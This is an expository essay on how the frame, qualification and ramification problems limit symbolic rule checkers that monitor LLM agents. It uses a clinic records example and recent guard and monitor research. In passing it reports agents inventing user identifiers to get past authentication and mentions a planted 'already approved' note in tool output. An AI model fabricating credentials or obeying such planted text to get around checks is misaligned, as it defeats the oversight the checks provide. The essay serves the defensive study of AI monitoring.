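# The frame and qualification problems as limits on symbolic ethical checks of LLM agents

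## How a symbolic ethical check of an LLM agent works

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts through tools. It can send a message, cancel a booking or delete a file, and some of these actions are irreversible. A symbolic ethical check is one way to constrain such an agent. Before an action runs, a separate program called the symbolic checker applies explicit logical rules to determine whether the action is allowed. The checker cannot read an email or a policy document, so it works on a world model, a formal description of the possible states of the situation, the available actions and their effects. In many recent designs, a language model writes some or all of this description.

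The idea of acting from a formal description is much older than language models. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) held that a program capable of acting intelligently needs a general representation of the world to interpret its inputs. Researchers who tried to write such representations in logic soon had difficulty describing actions completely. The frame problem and the qualification problem are the best-known forms of this difficulty, and both appear to apply to any checker that relies on a formal account of what an agent's actions do.

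### A clinic's records assistant

Suppose a clinic's records assistant is an LLM agent with three tools: `delete(folder)`, `restore(folder)` and `send(record, recipient)`. The clinic imposes two rules. Under Rule A, staff must always be able to read every patient's allergy list. Under Rule B, no record may be sent without the patient's consent.

A state in the world model is a collection of fluents, facts that actions can change, such as "folder F exists". Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible or to have its listed effects, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. The standard notation for actions described in this way is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Stripped of its brackets, a PDDL-like model of the clinic might run:

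```
delete(folder)
  precondition:  exists(folder)
  effect:        not exists(folder)

restore(folder)
  precondition:  in_backup(folder)
  effect:        exists(folder)

send(record, recipient)
  precondition:  some existing folder contains the record
  effect:        has_copy(recipient, record)

law:     readable(list) exactly when some existing folder contains the list

Rule A:  readable(allergy_list(patient)), for every patient, in every state
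Rule B:  send(record, recipient) only if consented(record, recipient)
```

Consent is not a precondition of `send`, because the mail software will deliver a record whether or not the patient agreed. Preconditions determine whether an action is possible, while Rule B determines whether it is permitted. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings, similarly separates "tool contracts" (a payment tool needs a positive amount) from "policy specifications" (the agent must check that no flight has been flown before it cancels a reservation).

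*SAGE* (2026) checks plans that a language model writes in a simulated household, using about 250 lines of hand-written rules. It describes writing the action entries for a new domain as a mechanical pass that lists, for each verb, the facts it requires and the facts it toggles. That description is fair for a simulator, where a programmer has already declared those facts. It is much less clear whether a clinic has a finished list of this kind.

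### From text to verdict

Suppose a staff member writes, "Clear out the old folders, then send Ms Lindqvist's record to her insurer." The agent lists the folders, opens some correspondence and proposes `delete(F)`. A language model called the extractor must then turn the text and the observations into formal facts: F exists, F contains Ms Lindqvist's allergy list, and she has or has not consented to the disclosure.

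The extractor may also write the action entries and the rules. These stay the same from one request to the next, so people can check them once. In the workflow of He and colleagues, a language model drafts the contracts and the policy formulas, and the researchers then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the drafts and adding what is missing. But the state changes with every step, and nobody can review it before each call. *MENTOR* (2026), another monitor for tool-using agents, uses a "labeler" model to convert tasks and tool outputs written in ordinary language into formal events while the agent is running.

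*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reads the facts directly from the application's database, without using a language model. It gives no weight to text in tool outputs, so a planted note claiming "the customer has already approved" has no effect. This is a strong defence where the database has a field for the relevant fact. The clinic's file system can show that F exists, but Ms Lindqvist's consent may be a sentence in a scanned letter, which the check would need some way to read.

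Once it has a state, the checker derives the consequences of the proposed action. It first tests the precondition. Then it builds the next state: it adds the fluents that the action makes true, removes those that the action makes false, carries everything else over and applies the law. Write *s* for the current state, *a* for the action and result(*s*, *a*) for the state so derived. The clinic's checker permits *a* exactly when

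- *s* satisfies the precondition of *a*,
- *s* satisfies Rule B, if *a* is a `send`, and
- result(*s*, *a*) satisfies Rule A.

The precondition for `delete(F)` holds, and the next state lacks `exists(F)`. If no other existing folder contains Ms Lindqvist's allergy list, the law makes the list unreadable, so the deletion violates Rule A and the checker blocks it. A `send` to the insurer only adds the insurer's new copy to the state, so it does not violate Rule A, and the verdict depends on whether the state contains her consent. The check uses no language model. Much of its appeal is that the same state and proposal always produce the same verdict. *GAVEL* (2026) uses the same kind of symbolic prediction for a robot with nine actions, including grasping, opening and placing one object inside another.

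Many rules can't be checked from a single step. If patients can withdraw consent, Rule B requires that Ms Lindqvist agreed at some point and has not withdrawn since. Sankar and colleagues handle such rules with operators over the recorded history, including one for "this happened earlier" and one for "this has held continuously since that". If the checker treated a missing entry as a "no", a gap in the record would make "has not withdrawn" true, so their system denies any call for which a relevant fact is missing or malformed. It allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the whole evaluation runs without error. A shield, by contrast, blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation later.

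An action can fail the check without ending the task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models for LLM agents, describes using a world model as a verifier to decide whether to execute, replace or revise an action. In the clinic, the checker could send the proposal back with the rule it broke and a hint to ask Ms Lindqvist for her consent. When Sankar et al. returned this sort of feedback instead of a bare refusal, agents recovered from 48 blocked actions, up from 34. He et al. go further by giving the agent a plan, verified in advance, that it can return to after an action is blocked. Across 207 tasks, their agents succeeded on average 1.7 times as often as agents using the best rival method.

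Sending a proposal back also gives the agent another chance to find a bad way to complete the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which the checks stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication. This is a single study, and the later results with verified plans are far better, but it is a reason not to judge a check only by how many actions it blocks.

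### What the check proves

When the checker permits an action, it has proved that the action breaks no rule in the world model, given the state, the action entries and the rules. The proof applies to the actual clinic only if the model is accurate, at least in the respects that the rules depend on.

Sankar and colleagues wrote their policies in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that their program allows a call only when the call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. Their guarantee about the outside world holds provided that the observations faithfully reflect the real system and every consequential call passes through the monitor. It covers only the policy as people reviewed and formalised it.

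On a benchmark of customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, agents without the guard executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, while agents with it executed none. The researchers also had a language model judge the same episodes against the original policy, written in ordinary English. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guard and 5.6% with it, though the second figure is only approximate because the judge makes mistakes. Agents with the guard may still have acted against what the company wanted, because the formal policy covers only the part of the written one that a check on tool calls can enforce.

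A checker can therefore be wrong about the world in two ways even when its logic is correct. A false permit occurs when it allows an action that actually breaks the rule. For example, if the extractor mistakes Ms Lindqvist's letter agreeing to treatment for consent to disclosure, the checker finds `consented` in the state and allows her record to go to the insurer. A false block occurs when the checker forbids an acceptable action, for instance because the extractor missed a folder containing a second readable copy of her allergy list. Dantas and colleagues call the result of a false permit "false assurance", since approval of an unsafe plan may leave people more confident than they would have been with no check.

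False blocks also make agents less useful. On a second benchmark, built to test resistance to attack, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A deliberately strict policy caused this drop, not a faulty model, but a model that errs on the side of caution would also stop users from completing harmless tasks.

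Checking that a world model runs does little to show that it represents the problem correctly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write complete world models of nine simple games with known rules. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran and were internally consistent, and 28 of those matched the reference model exactly. A mismatch is not always a mistake, because some situations can reasonably be formalised in several ways. Still, as the researchers point out, a correct planner cannot compensate for a model of the wrong problem, and the same is true of a correct checker.

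After each call, the monitor of He and colleagues compares the tool's output with the output the contract specifies. If they differ, the contract must be unsound, so the monitor aborts the task. This check catches only errors that appear in the output, and only after the action has run. If `delete(F)` returns "success", the output matches the contract regardless of what has happened to the allergy list.

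### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed the general form of this idea under the name "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the clinic, the action entries and the law are the world model, the two rules are the specification, and the checker is a very limited verifier. The clinic's checker gives only a yes-or-no answer about single actions, whereas the proposal aims for quantitative guarantees for highly autonomous systems and for systems in safety-critical settings.

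Training an agent to respect consent and protect allergy lists may be useful, but supporters of symbolic checks object that it gives no guarantee. Good behaviour on any number of tests does not establish what the agent will do in the next situation. A certificate covers every case that the world model covers, and an outsider can audit it. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), who extend the programme to ethical rules in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, add that training combines pursuing goals and respecting norms in one opaque policy, so nobody can inspect or contest the norms separately. Dantas and colleagues similarly argue that when a model is trained on a written list of principles, two principles may conflict, and the model cannot prove that it complied with either.

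These are good reasons to want a certificate, but it holds only relative to the world model, so its value depends on how accurate that model is. Djaffal and colleagues consider it impractical to write a model by hand for every new situation, which is why designers turn to language models. A person or a machine writing the model faces the same old difficulties of describing actions in logic.

The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every case. The entry for `send` contains nothing about allergy lists, yet the checker has to derive that every list readable before the message was sent is still readable afterwards. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, which follow from how facts are connected. The entry for `delete` refers only to a folder, so without the law that connects folders to lists, the checker would permit the deletion of a patient's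 only allergy list. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed in the real world. In the model, `restore` has one precondition, but in the clinic it also needs an uncorrupted backup, enough disk space and a working network, among other things. A plan that relies on restoring a lost allergy list can therefore pass the check and leave the staff without it.

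## Stating what an action leaves unchanged and what it changes indirectly

The clinic's checker carries over to the next state the value of every fluent that an action's entry does not mention. A programmer would hardly notice this step, because a computer's memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them. Ordinary deductive logic has no such default, so any conclusion about the next state needs a premise about that state.

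### Frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem in 1969 while trying to prove that a person who looks up a friend's number in the phone book and dials it will end up talking to the friend. The proof failed because their premises covered what looking up and dialling achieve, but did not imply that, after the look-up, the caller still had a telephone or that the friend was still at home. They added a premise stating that both remained true, admitted that it was ad hoc, and noted that with *n* actions and *m* fluents they might need *mn* such premises.

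The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*, by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, has a simpler example with two actions:

```
after paint(x, c):   the colour of x is c
after move(x, p):    the position of x is p
```

Object A is red and stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. It should now be blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the two formulas that state what painting and moving change. The formulas are compatible with a world in which moving an object changes its colour, and deduction yields only what is true in every world that fits the premises. Deriving the colour requires adding frame axioms, which state what an action does not affect: moving an object does not change its colour, and painting an object does not change its position.

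Most actions leave most properties (fluents) unchanged, so a description with M actions and N fluents needs almost MN frame axioms. For example, a world model with 10 actions and 50 fluents has 500 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 20 of those pairs are changes and the other 480 each need a frame axiom. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) gives a higher figure, about 2 × 10 × 50 = 1,000 in the worst case, because it uses separate axioms for a true fluent that stays true and a false one that stays false.

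A computer can easily store a thousand axioms, but someone has to think of them all, and an eleventh action with two effects would need another 48. Some of the axioms will also be false. For example, an axiom that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged fails if the mover drops the object into a pot of paint.

People seem to rely on a general rule that an action changes nothing unless there is reason to think it does. Shanahan calls this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so it cannot express this law directly. A rule with an open-ended list of exceptions needs a logic in which new premises can remove conclusions. For example, learning about the pot of paint should make the reasoner withdraw the conclusion that the object is still blue.

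### Listing only what changes

Planning programs got around the difficulty early on by moving inertia out of the logic and into the program. The convention takes its name from STRIPS, a planner of the early 1970s. As De Giacomo and Levesque describe it in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, the state is a database of simple facts, and an action is an operation that adds or removes just the facts that change:

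```
next state = (current state − facts the action removes) + facts the action adds
```

The clinic's checker builds its next state in the same way. The model with 10 actions and 50 fluents then needs 20 effect entries and no frame axioms. PDDL inherits this convention, so an extractor that writes PDDL need not state that sending a message leaves folders in place. McCarthy and Hayes had already sketched a similar convention, in which an action's description names the fluents that change and the reader presumes that the others stay the same.

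The convention is also fast, because the program never examines the facts that stay the same. De Giacomo and Levesque suggest that the slowness of general theorem proving is arguably why many researchers abandoned richer logics for STRIPS.

In its basic form, though, the database has to be complete. Any fact not in it is treated as false, so it cannot record that the consent letter is in either F or G when nobody knows which. Researchers who wanted to reason from partial knowledge still needed a way to state inertia inside the logic.

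### Persistence as a default

McCarthy introduced a method called circumscription in 1980 and applied it to the frame problem in the mid-1980s. The axioms include a special predicate, Ab, for "abnormal", and a single general axiom takes the place of all the frame axioms:

```
if f holds in s, and f is not abnormal with respect to action a in s,
then f holds in result(s, a)
```

Other axioms specify when something is abnormal. Going to sleep, for example, is abnormal with respect to being awake. Circumscription then minimizes abnormality. Among the histories that satisfy the axioms, it discards any that has all of another's abnormalities and at least one more. A conclusion follows if it holds in every remaining history. Since this depends on what the axioms leave out, adding an axiom can remove an earlier conclusion, as the law of inertia requires.

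Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the method on a very small story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting with a loaded gun kills, which is abnormal with respect to staying alive. No axiom makes anything abnormal with respect to waiting. Obviously the person should die, but two histories survive the minimisation:

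| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | shooting ends "alive" |
| Unintended history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | waiting ends "loaded" |

Each history contains one abnormality, and neither history's set of abnormalities includes the other's, so circumscription keeps both. It therefore implies only that the person is alive or dead at the end of the story. The unintended history comes from reasoning backwards. If one starts by assuming that the person survives the last step by default, the gun cannot have been loaded at that point, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other logics for default reasoning.

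The same fault would matter in the clinic. Suppose staff file the only copy of an allergy list in folder F on Monday, nothing happens on Tuesday, and the agent proposes `delete(F)` on Wednesday. A checker built on this form of circumscription would have to allow for a history in which the list disappears from the folder on Tuesday. It therefore could not prove that the deletion breaks Rule A, and if it blocked only proven violations, it would allow the deletion.

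Preferring histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible gives the right answer here. Hanks and McDermott credit this idea to Yoav Shoham but point out that it would be wrong for other stories. For example, if several years pass before the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded. They also object that this preference would be the real theory of reasoning, and the circumscription axiom only a complicated way of writing it down.

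Their result was widely taken as a blow to default reasoning as a whole. But according to Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, the argument never touched a rule that Raymond Reiter had proposed in 1980: if a fact held before an action, and it is consistent to assume that the fact still holds afterwards, then it does. Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about abnormality instead. Later researchers combined Reiter's rule with effects written as one-way rules, which for the shooting story might read:

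```
loaded after waiting   ←  loaded before waiting, and no proof that it is unloaded
dead after shooting    ←  loaded before shooting
```

The second rule does not allow the reverse inference, from the person's survival to an unloaded gun. No other rule supports that conclusion, so the gun stays loaded and the person dies. Programs called answer set solvers automate this kind of reasoning. By 2001 engineers had used the approach in a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed.

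### Successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published another solution, which works in classical logic and needs no defaults. It treats the fluents one at a time and states exactly when each of them is true after an action. Write do(*a*, *s*) for the situation that follows when action *a* happens in situation *s*, γ⁺ for the conditions under which *a* makes the fluent F true, and γ⁻ for the conditions under which *a* makes it false. The successor state axiom for F is

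```
F(do(a, s))  ≡  γ⁺(a, s) ∨ ( F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s) )
```

A statement F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

Soutchanski derives such axioms in a few steps, which also work for `exists` in the clinic. In the model, `restore(x)` is the only action that makes `exists(x)` true, and `delete(x)` is the only one that makes it false. These facts give γ⁺ and γ⁻. The next step is an assumption: the two lists are complete. If a folder did not exist before an action and exists afterwards, the action must have been `restore(x)`, and if it existed before and is now gone, the action must have been `delete(x)`. Put together, this gives

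```
exists(x, do(a, s))  ≡  a = restore(x) ∨ ( exists(x, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(x) )
```

If the agent proposes `delete(F)` while F exists, the left-hand option fails because the action is not `restore(F)`, and the right-hand option fails because the action is `delete(F)`. F therefore does not exist afterwards. If the action is a `send`, or the deletion of a different folder, the right-hand option holds and F still exists. Because *a* ranges over every action, the axiom contains all the frame axioms for `exists`.

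The calculation also assumes that different names stand for different things. On a real file system, two paths can lead to the same folder. Unless the model records this, the checker will conclude that deleting the folder under one name leaves it in place under the other.

A model with 50 fluents needs 50 successor state axioms in place of 480 frame axioms, plus one precondition axiom for each of the 10 actions. Most of the 50 are short because few actions affect any given fluent. Ten actions with two effects each can change at most 20 fluents, so for the remaining 30 or more, the axiom is just F(do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ F(*s*), which means that the fluent never changes.

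That is a very strong claim about the world, and it comes entirely from the completeness assumption. De Giacomo and Levesque illustrate the form of these axioms with a fluent for being broken. An object is broken after an action if

- the action was dropping it and the object is fragile,
- the action was exploding a bomb near it, or
- it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

This is a well-formed successor state axiom, but in the model, a vase that someone crushes in a vice stays intact. No inference in the logic can show that crushing is missing from the list.

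Other people's actions cause the same problem. De Giacomo and Levesque describe a robot that opens a door in a building. The robot can conclude that the door will stay open until it closes it again only if no one else is in the building. They therefore attach a condition to each axiom. The axiom for the door applies only while the robot is alone, and when the robot is in front of the door, it uses a sensor reading instead to determine whether the door is open. If the robot closes a door and later finds it open, it can infer that it is not alone.

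The clinic is like the building with other occupants, because staff also move and delete folders. Its checker could rely on the axiom for `exists` while the agent has exclusive access to a folder, and otherwise look at the file system again just before each deletion. For facts it cannot look up, the checker depends on somebody having listed the causes correctly. Lenhart Schubert, whose *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* prepared the way for Reiter's axioms, suspected that the ultimate limitation of his approach was that there may be no uniform strategy for deciding which agents can affect which fluents.

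### Indirect effects

Suppose now that Ms Lindqvist's chart does not contain her allergy list, but only a link to a file in folder F. An extractor that writes down direct effects will give `delete` a single effect, that the folder no longer exists. If the model also treats `readable` as an ordinary fluent, with no law connecting it to folders, then no action changes it and its successor state axiom is

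```
readable(list, do(a, s))  ≡  readable(list, s)
```

The list is readable before the deletion, so the checker proves that it is readable afterwards and permits `delete(F)`. The proof contains no mistakes, but a nurse who then opens the chart finds a dead link.

Solving the frame problem makes this sort of omission more dangerous. With effect axioms alone, the checker could not have proved anything about the list after the deletion, and a cautious design would have blocked the action or asked a person. With inertia built in, the checker infers by default that the list has not changed. An omitted indirect effect, or ramification, therefore leads the checker to prove that an impermissible action is permitted.

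One repair is to list the indirect effect under `delete` as though it were direct, so that deleting a folder also makes every list whose link points into it unreadable. This works, and PDDL supports it with conditional effects. But whoever writes the action descriptions must then repeat the effect for every other tool that can remove a folder, such as one that archives old records or merges duplicates. The basic form of Reiter's method depends on listing indirect effects in this way. Soutchanski calls it a strong assumption that the writer has made all indirect effects explicit, though he adds that dependencies without cycles cause no difficulty.

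It takes less writing to state the dependence once and let the checker derive its consequences. The obvious way to do this is with a state constraint, which rules out certain states. In the clinic, the constraint could be that if a list is readable and its link points into a folder, then that folder exists. After `delete(F)`, the old facts about the list violate this constraint, so something else must have changed, but the constraint does not determine what. It allows either that the list has become unreadable or that the list is still readable and its link now points somewhere else. Both possibilities involve one change besides the deletion, so a preference for fewer changes does not decide between them.

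A lamp with two switches in series shows the same weakness. The constraint is that the lamp is on exactly when both switches are up. Suppose the second switch is up and someone raises the first. People expect the lamp to come on, but the constraint would also be satisfied if the lamp stayed off and the second switch dropped. People rule this out because they know that the switches control the lamp and not the reverse. A plain "if and only if" does not express that direction.

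For this reason, several researchers in the 1990s added causation to the logic. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, introduced a predicate stating that a proposition is caused to be true or false. The cause can be an action, as when loading a gun causes it to be loaded, or a fact, as when a switch being up causes a lamp to be on. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, gave a test for possible next states that requires every change to have a cause. The test starts with the facts that a proposed next state shares with the current one, adds the action's direct effects, and applies the causal rules. The proposed state is possible only if the result is exactly the set of facts in that state.

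The clinic's causal rule would be: if a list's link points into a folder, and the folder does not exist, this causes the list to be unreadable. In the current state F exists, the link points into F and the list is readable. The direct effect of `delete(F)` is that F does not exist. The test then gives these results:

| Proposed next state | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F gone, link points into F, list unreadable | possible | the rule causes the list to be unreadable |
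| F gone, link points elsewhere, list readable | impossible | nothing causes the link to move |
| F gone, link points into F, list readable | impossible | the rule makes the list unreadable |

Only the correct state passes the test, so the checker derives the broken link and blocks the deletion under Rule A. If the model's author leaves out the causal rule, the state in which F is gone and the list is still readable becomes possible, because it contains exactly the facts that carry over plus the direct effect. The state with the unreadable list becomes impossible, because nothing in the model causes that change. Omitting that one line therefore leads the checker to prove, falsely, that the list is still readable.

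In the Space Shuttle program, flipping a switch had one direct effect, a change in the switch's position, and separate rules describing the control system supplied the indirect effects. Lifschitz gives this as the reason its designers chose default rules over axioms of Reiter's kind, which do not extend easily to indirect effects. Later action languages, which are notations for describing actions and causal laws, include the distinction between direct and indirect effects. C+, the subject of *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents*, belongs to a line of work that separates being true from being caused. Later versions of PDDL have a simpler device, the derived predicate, which the planner recalculates in every state. The clinic's law has this form, making a list readable exactly when some existing folder contains it. It gives the right answer for ordinary files, but it would give a wrong one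 if the extractor found the link in the chart's folder and recorded that the folder contains the list.

### How far the problem is solved

Shanahan considers the frame problem, in its technical form, "more-or-less solved", and writes that even researchers who work strictly in logic no longer see it as a serious obstacle. Lifschitz writes that Reiter's 1980 rule had been "fully exonerated" by 2001. Both judgements concern the logical task of describing briefly what an action leaves unchanged and drawing the right conclusions from that description. The evidence for that task is good, since several methods pass the test that the original form of circumscription failed, and at least one has worked on a complicated piece of engineering.

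Some kinds of change took longer to handle. Reiter said that his solution works "sometimes". Soutchanski explains that this means it works for simple actions that happen one at a time, have a definite outcome and take no time. Shanahan says a full solution must also cover concurrent actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects, all of which an LLM agent can encounter in an ordinary office.

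Concurrency is probably the most pressing problem. Suppose F and G each contain a copy of a patient's allergy list, and two agents propose `delete(F)` and `delete(G)` at the same time. Each proposal passes a check against the current state because the other copy would remain, but together they leave the patient with no list. Effects can also be uncertain. If a message may not reach its recipient, the checker has to evaluate more than one possible next state. Change can also be continuous, as when a backup disk gradually fills up and no action marks the moment when `restore` stops working.

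Logicians have built languages for these cases too. McCain and Turner's later *Causal Theories of Action and Change* covers indirect effects, concurrent actions, uncertain outcomes and things that change by themselves. But a checker can handle these cases only if its designers choose a language that supports them. Basic PDDL, which allows only one action at a time and one outcome per action, does not support them.

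An extractor that writes in PDDL or an action language therefore doesn't need to produce 480 frame axioms, or any at all, and where the language supports causal rules it can state each dependence once. This is a working solution to the logical problem, so that problem is no reason to reject a symbolic check. Whether the list of effects and dependencies is complete is an empirical question that depends on the clinic's software and how its staff use it. A solver can derive everything that follows from the entry for `delete`, but a person or a program has to open Ms Lindqvist's chart to find out that it links into F.

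## Conditions for an action that cannot all be listed

Besides an uncorrupted backup and enough disk space, the clinic's `restore(folder)` needs a current licence for the backup software, an account with permission to write to that part of the disk, and the key that decrypts the backup. Each condition is easy to write down once somebody has thought of it, but the list never looks finished.

### The rowboat

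McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, called the impossibility of listing every condition for an action the qualification problem. His example is the common-sense rule that if people get into a boat and someone propels it to the far shore, they will then be on the far shore. The rule is false as it stands, because the boat may leak or have no oars. Adding those two conditions doesn't help much, since a critic can always demand another exception, such as McCarthy's case of a passing hawk hitting a diesel boat's exhaust stack with a cow turd.

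Three years later, in *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagined giving a literal-minded person the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, where six people must cross a river in a two-seat rowboat. The person suggests walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. Told the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might lack oars or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a sentence saying that nothing can go wrong with the boat. People solve the puzzle without such a sentence, and McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning that explains how.

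*Reasoning About Action II* (Ginsberg and Smith, 1988) separates three difficulties with an action's conditions. The model's vocabulary may be too poor to express a condition, as when the clinic's model has no fluent for licences. Even with the right vocabulary, there may be too many conditions to write down. And a program may not have time to check them all before every action. The paper addresses only the second and third difficulties.

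However fast a program is, a condition it has checked can also change before it acts. A car won't start with a potato in its tailpipe, but a driver who inspects the tailpipe still has to walk to the front door and sit down, and Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem* that somebody could block the tailpipe in the meantime. The clinic's disk can likewise fill up between the check and the call.

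### A fixed list or a default

Reiter's answer was to list the important conditions and ignore the minor ones. Write Poss(*a*, *s*) for "action *a* is possible in situation *s*". The clinic's entry for `restore` then becomes

```
Poss(restore(x), s)  ≡  in_backup(x, s)
```

PDDL preconditions work the same way. The checker can use ordinary deduction and has very little to check. But the axiom is false, and sooner or later an observation will contradict it. In Thielscher's example, an axiom implies that a robot can move any block as long as nothing obstructs the block or its destination. The robot tries to move such a block and fails, perhaps because the block is stuck to the table. The observed failure contradicts the axiom, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A program can avoid that by stopping, as the monitor of He and colleagues does when a tool's output violates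 its contract, but then nothing in the model explains the failure.

The other approach gives the unlisted conditions a collective name. Let Π(*a*, *s*) stand for the listed conditions and Ab(*a*, *s*) for the presence of anything abnormal that would prevent *a*:

```
Poss(a, s)  if  Π(a, s) ∧ ¬Ab(a, s)

disk_full(s)       →  Ab(restore(x), s)
licence_lapsed(s)  →  Ab(restore(x), s)
```

The reasoner assumes that Ab is false unless the facts imply otherwise. McCarthy used circumscription for this, which he later also tried on the frame problem. He saw that the first rule looks empty, since it seems to amount to "a tool works unless it doesn't". He replied that the rule is still useful to a planner because it suggests a plan that uses the tool.

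The list of known causes can now stay unfinished. When the technicians discover another cause, they add a line and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If `restore` fails for an unlisted reason, the checker can infer without contradiction that Ab was true. This partly addresses the difficulty that Ginsberg and Smith set aside, since the model can at least represent that something has gone wrong when it has no symbol for the cause.

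How finely the model divides abnormality affects which assumptions an exception blocks. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, observes that everything is abnormal in some way, so he attaches abnormality to particular aspects of a thing. An ostrich is abnormal with respect to flying, but one can still assume that it has feathers. In the clinic, a lapsed backup licence should stop every `restore` but not affect `send`, while a corrupt archive should stop only the restoration of the folders in it.

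### What a default conclusion is worth

Suppose Ms Lindqvist's allergy list is in folder G, and another copy is in an older folder, F, which exists only in the backup. The agent plans to restore F and then delete G. Using the default, the checker concludes that the restoration will work, so the list will be readable in F once G is gone and the plan satisfies Rule A. Then a message arrives that the disk is full. This contradicts none of the facts the checker started from, but the checker has to withdraw its approval.

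A new fact can overturn a default conclusion, but not a classical proof. A default conclusion can be false even when every recorded fact is true, because it also depends on no other fact being relevant. McCarthy wrote that such a conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle, convention guarantees this. If six real people faced the same problem at a river, he would treat the boat's safety as a hypothesis.

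So the checker has proved only that the list stays readable if nothing unusual prevents the restoration. An accurate certificate would include that condition. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) describes a planner that produces this kind of conditional output. When a plan needs a fact that nobody has stated and that the planner can't bring about, the planner returns a "hypothetical plan", which consists of the actions and the assumptions that remain to be verified. Those assumptions can all be expressed in the model's vocabulary, but the assumption that Ab is false also covers problems that the vocabulary has no terms for.

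Sankar and colleagues deny any call for which a relevant fact is missing, which is the opposite of assuming that all is well in the absence of evidence. A checker can use both policies if it applies them to different facts. For example, it can require a record of consent before a `send` without requiring a record that no hawk has passed over. The designers have to decide which policy applies to each fact, and for something like a corrupt backup either choice is defensible.

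The decision depends partly on why the default deserves trust. A default may be trustworthy because it is usually true, as when most restorations work. But McCarthy notes that a default may also rest on a convention about communication. A builder who leaves the top off a bird cage can't defend this by saying the customer never mentioned that the bird could fly, because the customer only has to mention it if the bird can't. That convention would still hold if most pet birds were flightless. In the clinic, silence about the backup is evidence that it works if the IT department has agreed to report faults and checks for them. Otherwise, the silence may only mean that nobody has tried a restoration since spring.

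### Blaming the wrong action

Assuming as few abnormalities as possible can also go wrong within the logic itself. In Thielscher's example, a robot has some glue and a block that it could either move or glue to the table. The robot should be able to glue the block down and should then be unable to move it. That history contains one abnormality, a block that won't move. But so does a history in which something is wrong with the block at the outset, so the gluing fails and the robot can move the block afterwards. Minimisation therefore doesn't rule out the second history. A faulty gripper or unusable glue would produce more histories of this kind. No action is possible in all of these histories, so the robot can't predict that any action will work.

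The same would happen if the clinic gave its agent a tool for cancelling software licences. A checker that only counted abnormalities would have to allow for a history in which the cancellation fails for no apparent reason and `restore` goes on working, so it couldn't prove that cancelling the backup licence puts the allergy lists at risk.

This closely resembles the story of the gun that unloads itself while someone waits, and the solution is similar. Thielscher treats an abnormality as a fluent, which actions can cause and which then persists. The reasoner assumes by default that no abnormality holds at the start and that none arises later without a cause, though an unexplained failure can still override this assumption. Gluing makes the block immovable, so that abnormality has a cause, but nothing causes the glue to fail, so the reasoner assumes that the glue works. Thielscher implemented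 the method in a programming language for controlling robots, which is decent evidence that this part of the problem has a workable solution. The method lets a checker draw the right conclusions from the causes in its model, but doesn't help find missing causes.

### One constraint, two readings

Some conditions don't need to be listed separately, because they follow from general facts about what states are possible. Ginsberg and Smith use the fact that two blocks can't be in the same place. If block B is already at the destination, moving block A there would violate this constraint, so the move seems impossible.

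They point out the flaw, which is that a powerful robot arm might knock B aside or squash it, in which case the move succeeds and the displacement of B is an indirect effect. Similarly, an engine can't run with a potato blocking its tailpipe, but turning the key might either do nothing or blow the potato out. The constraint is true under either outcome, so we can't deduce from it which one will happen.

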